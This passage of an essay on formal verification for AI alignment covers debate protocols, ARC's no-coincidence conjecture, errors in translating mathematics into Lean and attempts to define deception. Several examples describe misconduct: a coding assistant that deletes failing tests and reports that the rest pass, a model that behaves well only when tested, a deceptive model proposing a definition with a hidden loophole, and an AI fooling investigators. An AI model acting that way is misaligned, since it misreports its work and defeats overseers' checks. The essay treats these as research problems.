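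This works for every problem in PSPACE, because each can be rewritten as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns choosing texts and a polynomial-time judge then determines the winner. Alice can always win if the answer is "yes", and Bob can if it is "no". If Alice proposes a solution and Bob never replies, the judge can handle only the problems in NP.

Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE covers the same problems as debate with only one prover, but its proof uses arithmetization, which needs a formula for the computation, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. The theorem about debate relativizes, so we can treat the judge's opinions as an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places in the transcript the judge has to look at grows only logarithmically with the problem's length.

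Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play perfectly, which can take far more computation than any AI system has.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Let x be a 600-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Whenever Bob challenges an interval, she divides it again. Bob knows that Alice's argument contains an error, but he would have to factor x to trace it to a single number. Alice probably cannot find the error either. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had also come up in experiments.

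*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For example, an AI system that wrote a large program would have to document why every part of it works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to avoid writing everything out. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round the judge checks the remaining claim directly. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, and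 Bob loses whatever she earns.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains little from a flaw she cannot locate.

An honest Alice can count on winning under these conditions:

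- The right answer has evidence that a program could check in polynomial time if it could consult human judgement.
- Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that comes up.
- Her argument is *stable*. If each answer to a subquestion changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100.

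With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For any Alice who answers a share s of the questions correctly, there is a Bob who limits her average to s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. An honest Alice therefore earns the most on average if η is small enough. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, an honest Alice may lose, so the method sometimes rejects true claims to avoid rewarding errors.

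Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his size contains large factors. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, η contributes a factor of about 1.7 billion to the bound. Each extra subclaim per level makes the bound more than eight times as large. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs him requires the right answers. Experiments would be needed to show whether training would find him.

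A stronger prover could still help a lot with the theory. The July 2026 version of the paper leaves open whether the stability condition is necessary and how large Bob has to be. It also suggests that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new rules only for less exact ones. This makes sense because a mathematical proof is the kind of long chain that has a large ρ.

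The paper's history also shows a limit to how much a prover can help. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. Geoffrey Irving thanks Lean for rejecting his incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A better prover could have exposed the error sooner, but someone would still have had to choose a new definition that fits real arguments.

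Even a correct theorem about honesty may leave out something people care about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that nobody wanted disclosed.

### Explaining what a network does

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would behave disastrously, even if it has never done so in a test. It studies *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. The argument that Antihydra almost certainly never stops was of this kind.

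In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer compares this approach with sampling. Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers up to a million and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. Extrapolating from this sample gives 40,000 more even cases than odd ones in the whole million. A heuristic estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers balance out, so the difference is only 40. There are actually 530 more odd cases than even ones, so the heuristic estimate is much closer. ARC avoids assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles what testers have seen, because a model could behave well only during tests.

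A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the object we are studying has structure we have not noticed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. In the Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. For such a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C scrambled its inputs randomly, about 1,024 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 10^−445. Some circuits still have the property, such as one that flips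 every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a circuit C and a text of advice, and meets two conditions:

1. If C has property P, then V accepts C with some advice of polynomial length.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

The advice is meant to identify the structure that gives the circuit C the property. The verifier V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance is weaker evidence than a proof.

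If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The property is hard to decide because, for any circuit D with n inputs and one output, we can build a circuit C that has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. C leaves its input unchanged if D outputs 1 on the first n bits, and flips the last n bits otherwise.

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would also prove P ≠ NP. ARC also suspects that ZFC cannot prove the conjecture, because we may never rule out that some huge circuit has the property by chance. The conjecture is one of the most exact statements in alignment research, but even a superhuman prover might fail to settle it. It appears to have still been open in early December 2026.

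A good candidate for V would be useful even without a proof. Once we fix V and a limit on the length of the advice, the claim that V works is a Π1 statement, so a long enough search would find any failure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

ARC cares about the conjecture because trained networks are also surprising. A trained network performs far better on its training data than a network with random parameters would. If there is always an explanation for such a surprise, a program might use it to predict when the network will fail, even if the explanation is far too long for a person to understand.

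But a proof of the conjecture might not give ARC what it wants. Two earlier formulations did not work. In one, the property was that a circuit always outputs 1, and V could have just tried a few random inputs. Neyman thinks the current version is more likely to be true for a similarly unsatisfying reason than to be false for one. A prover that found such a proof would have done what the researchers asked, but they would have to rewrite the conjecture.

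In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and says its methods cannot yet explain even the simplest networks. Some cryptographic results imply limits on detecting hidden behaviour in a trained model, which is one reason ARC plans to observe models throughout training.

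ARC has not yet turned some of its other aims into mathematics. One is to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason, for example because it is trying to look trustworthy. According to Winer, nobody has stated this aim as a well-defined conjecture. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is the question of what to align a model to.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

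Gasarch's mother asked him whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it worked. Lean could verify this only if someone first defined what it means for an answering machine to work. In mathematics, too, Gasarch worries more about theorems being mistranslated into Lean than about bugs in Lean itself.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of a related problem. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-6 a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial wrongly. The model corrected the factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the statement but not the argument they had supplied.

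Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One bound in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof. They accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, but they warn about the written proof, which most mathematicians would read and learn from.

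A wrong translation of the statement itself is more serious. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and then sets r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, r is therefore 1, and Lean accepts theorems about it even though the textbook's r is undefined.

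Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can detect every mistake of this kind, even with an oracle for the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this result does not stop people from getting a particular statement right.

The task is often manageable. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, point out that people need to check only the main statement and the definitions it uses. An odd lemma in the middle of a complete proof cannot make a correctly stated theorem false. They examined ten goals in a project on multiplying whole numbers quickly. The project's website listed five as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered special cases.

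AI systems are not yet reliable at checking whether a translation matches the original statement. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests in which 17.9% of the translations that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the original statements. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened translations, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correct ones.

Checkers could compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which rests on definitions mathematicians have used for generations. Alignment has no comparable library of definitions.

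### Trying to define deception

Suppose we want to prove that a model does not deceive its user. Consider a coding assistant that runs ten tests on a program, deletes the seven that fail, and reports, "All remaining tests pass." The report is true, but most people would call it deceptive.

We can try to capture this with a formal condition on the model's answers. The third condition below requires that reading an answer never move the user's probability for a claim, such as "the program works", further from the model's own probability.

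| Condition | Deceptive answer that meets it | Honest answer that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model asserts is true | "All remaining tests pass" | An honest mistake |
| The model asserts only what it believes | "All remaining tests pass" | A line of dialogue in a story the user asked for |
| The answer never moves the user's belief further from the model's | Agreeing with a user who is already wrongly convinced that the program works | A mention of a rare side effect that makes the user too afraid of a safe drug |

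The second condition also needs a definition of belief. We might train a small program to read the model's internal activity and estimate the probability the model assigns to each sentence. A verifier could then try to prove that the model never asserts a sentence with a low estimate. But the theorem would be about the program's estimates, which might not match the model's beliefs. If the program gave high estimates to whatever the model was about to say, the model could lie and still meet the condition.

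The third condition also requires a model of the user, and no theorem can establish how a real person will react to an answer. Adding a condition that the system must not *intend* to mislead would require us to define intention. A system that never says anything also meets all three conditions, so we would need a separate requirement that it be useful.

A superhuman prover could expose such gaps, as with the warehouse cart rule, here by constructing systems that meet a condition in unexpected ways. But people disagree about whether some cases, such as a comforting half-truth, are deceptive.

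Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident, instead of defining bad behaviour directly. In our example, we could estimate how likely the user would be to complain after seeing everything the assistant did. This works well for the deleted tests, but it fails if the system can also fool the investigators, as Christiano acknowledges in the case of an AI takeover.

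A reader of Christiano's post objected that alignment depends on what a person wanted and on the circumstances, not only on the model. The same answer could be helpful to one user and misleading to another. The table supports part of this objection, because the only condition that catches the deleted tests refers to the user. A formal definition may still be possible, but some of the facts a proof would need have to come from studying people.

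### Using a prover that we do not trust

The optimistic view is that checkable proofs let people benefit from AI systems without trusting them. De Moura, who created the Lean proof assistant, argues in his slides *Lean* that we need it to verify the mathematics and code that AI produces. For example, a lab could ask an untrusted model to work on the open questions about debate, or to prove that a filter around another model works as specified.

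Proof checkers like Lean do not protect us from bad definitions. A deceptive model could not easily get a false theorem past Lean, but it could deliberately propose a definition of deception with a loophole we had missed, then validly prove that its successor was not deceptive under that definition. People therefore need to examine proposed definitions much more suspiciously than proofs.

Researchers also need to test the definitions on real models. A lab could train several models to mislead people in known ways and see whether a proposed condition catches them. A condition that catches all of them may still miss a more capable deceptive model. Anthropic suggested in August 2026 that automated research is well suited to failures that already have public benchmarks, such as deception. Automated research is riskier where people cannot judge the results well, because errors can pass unnoticed.

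The evidence so far suggests that definitions are the harder part. The first theorem on prover-estimator debate failed because of a definition, ARC discarded two versions of its conjecture before publishing one, and the simplest conditions for honesty all have obvious exceptions. Stronger provers should still speed up this work, because researchers could learn within hours what a new definition implies instead of spending months on a theorem that turns out to be false or irrelevant. They would help least with deciding what to align a model to, because there is not yet a definition to test.
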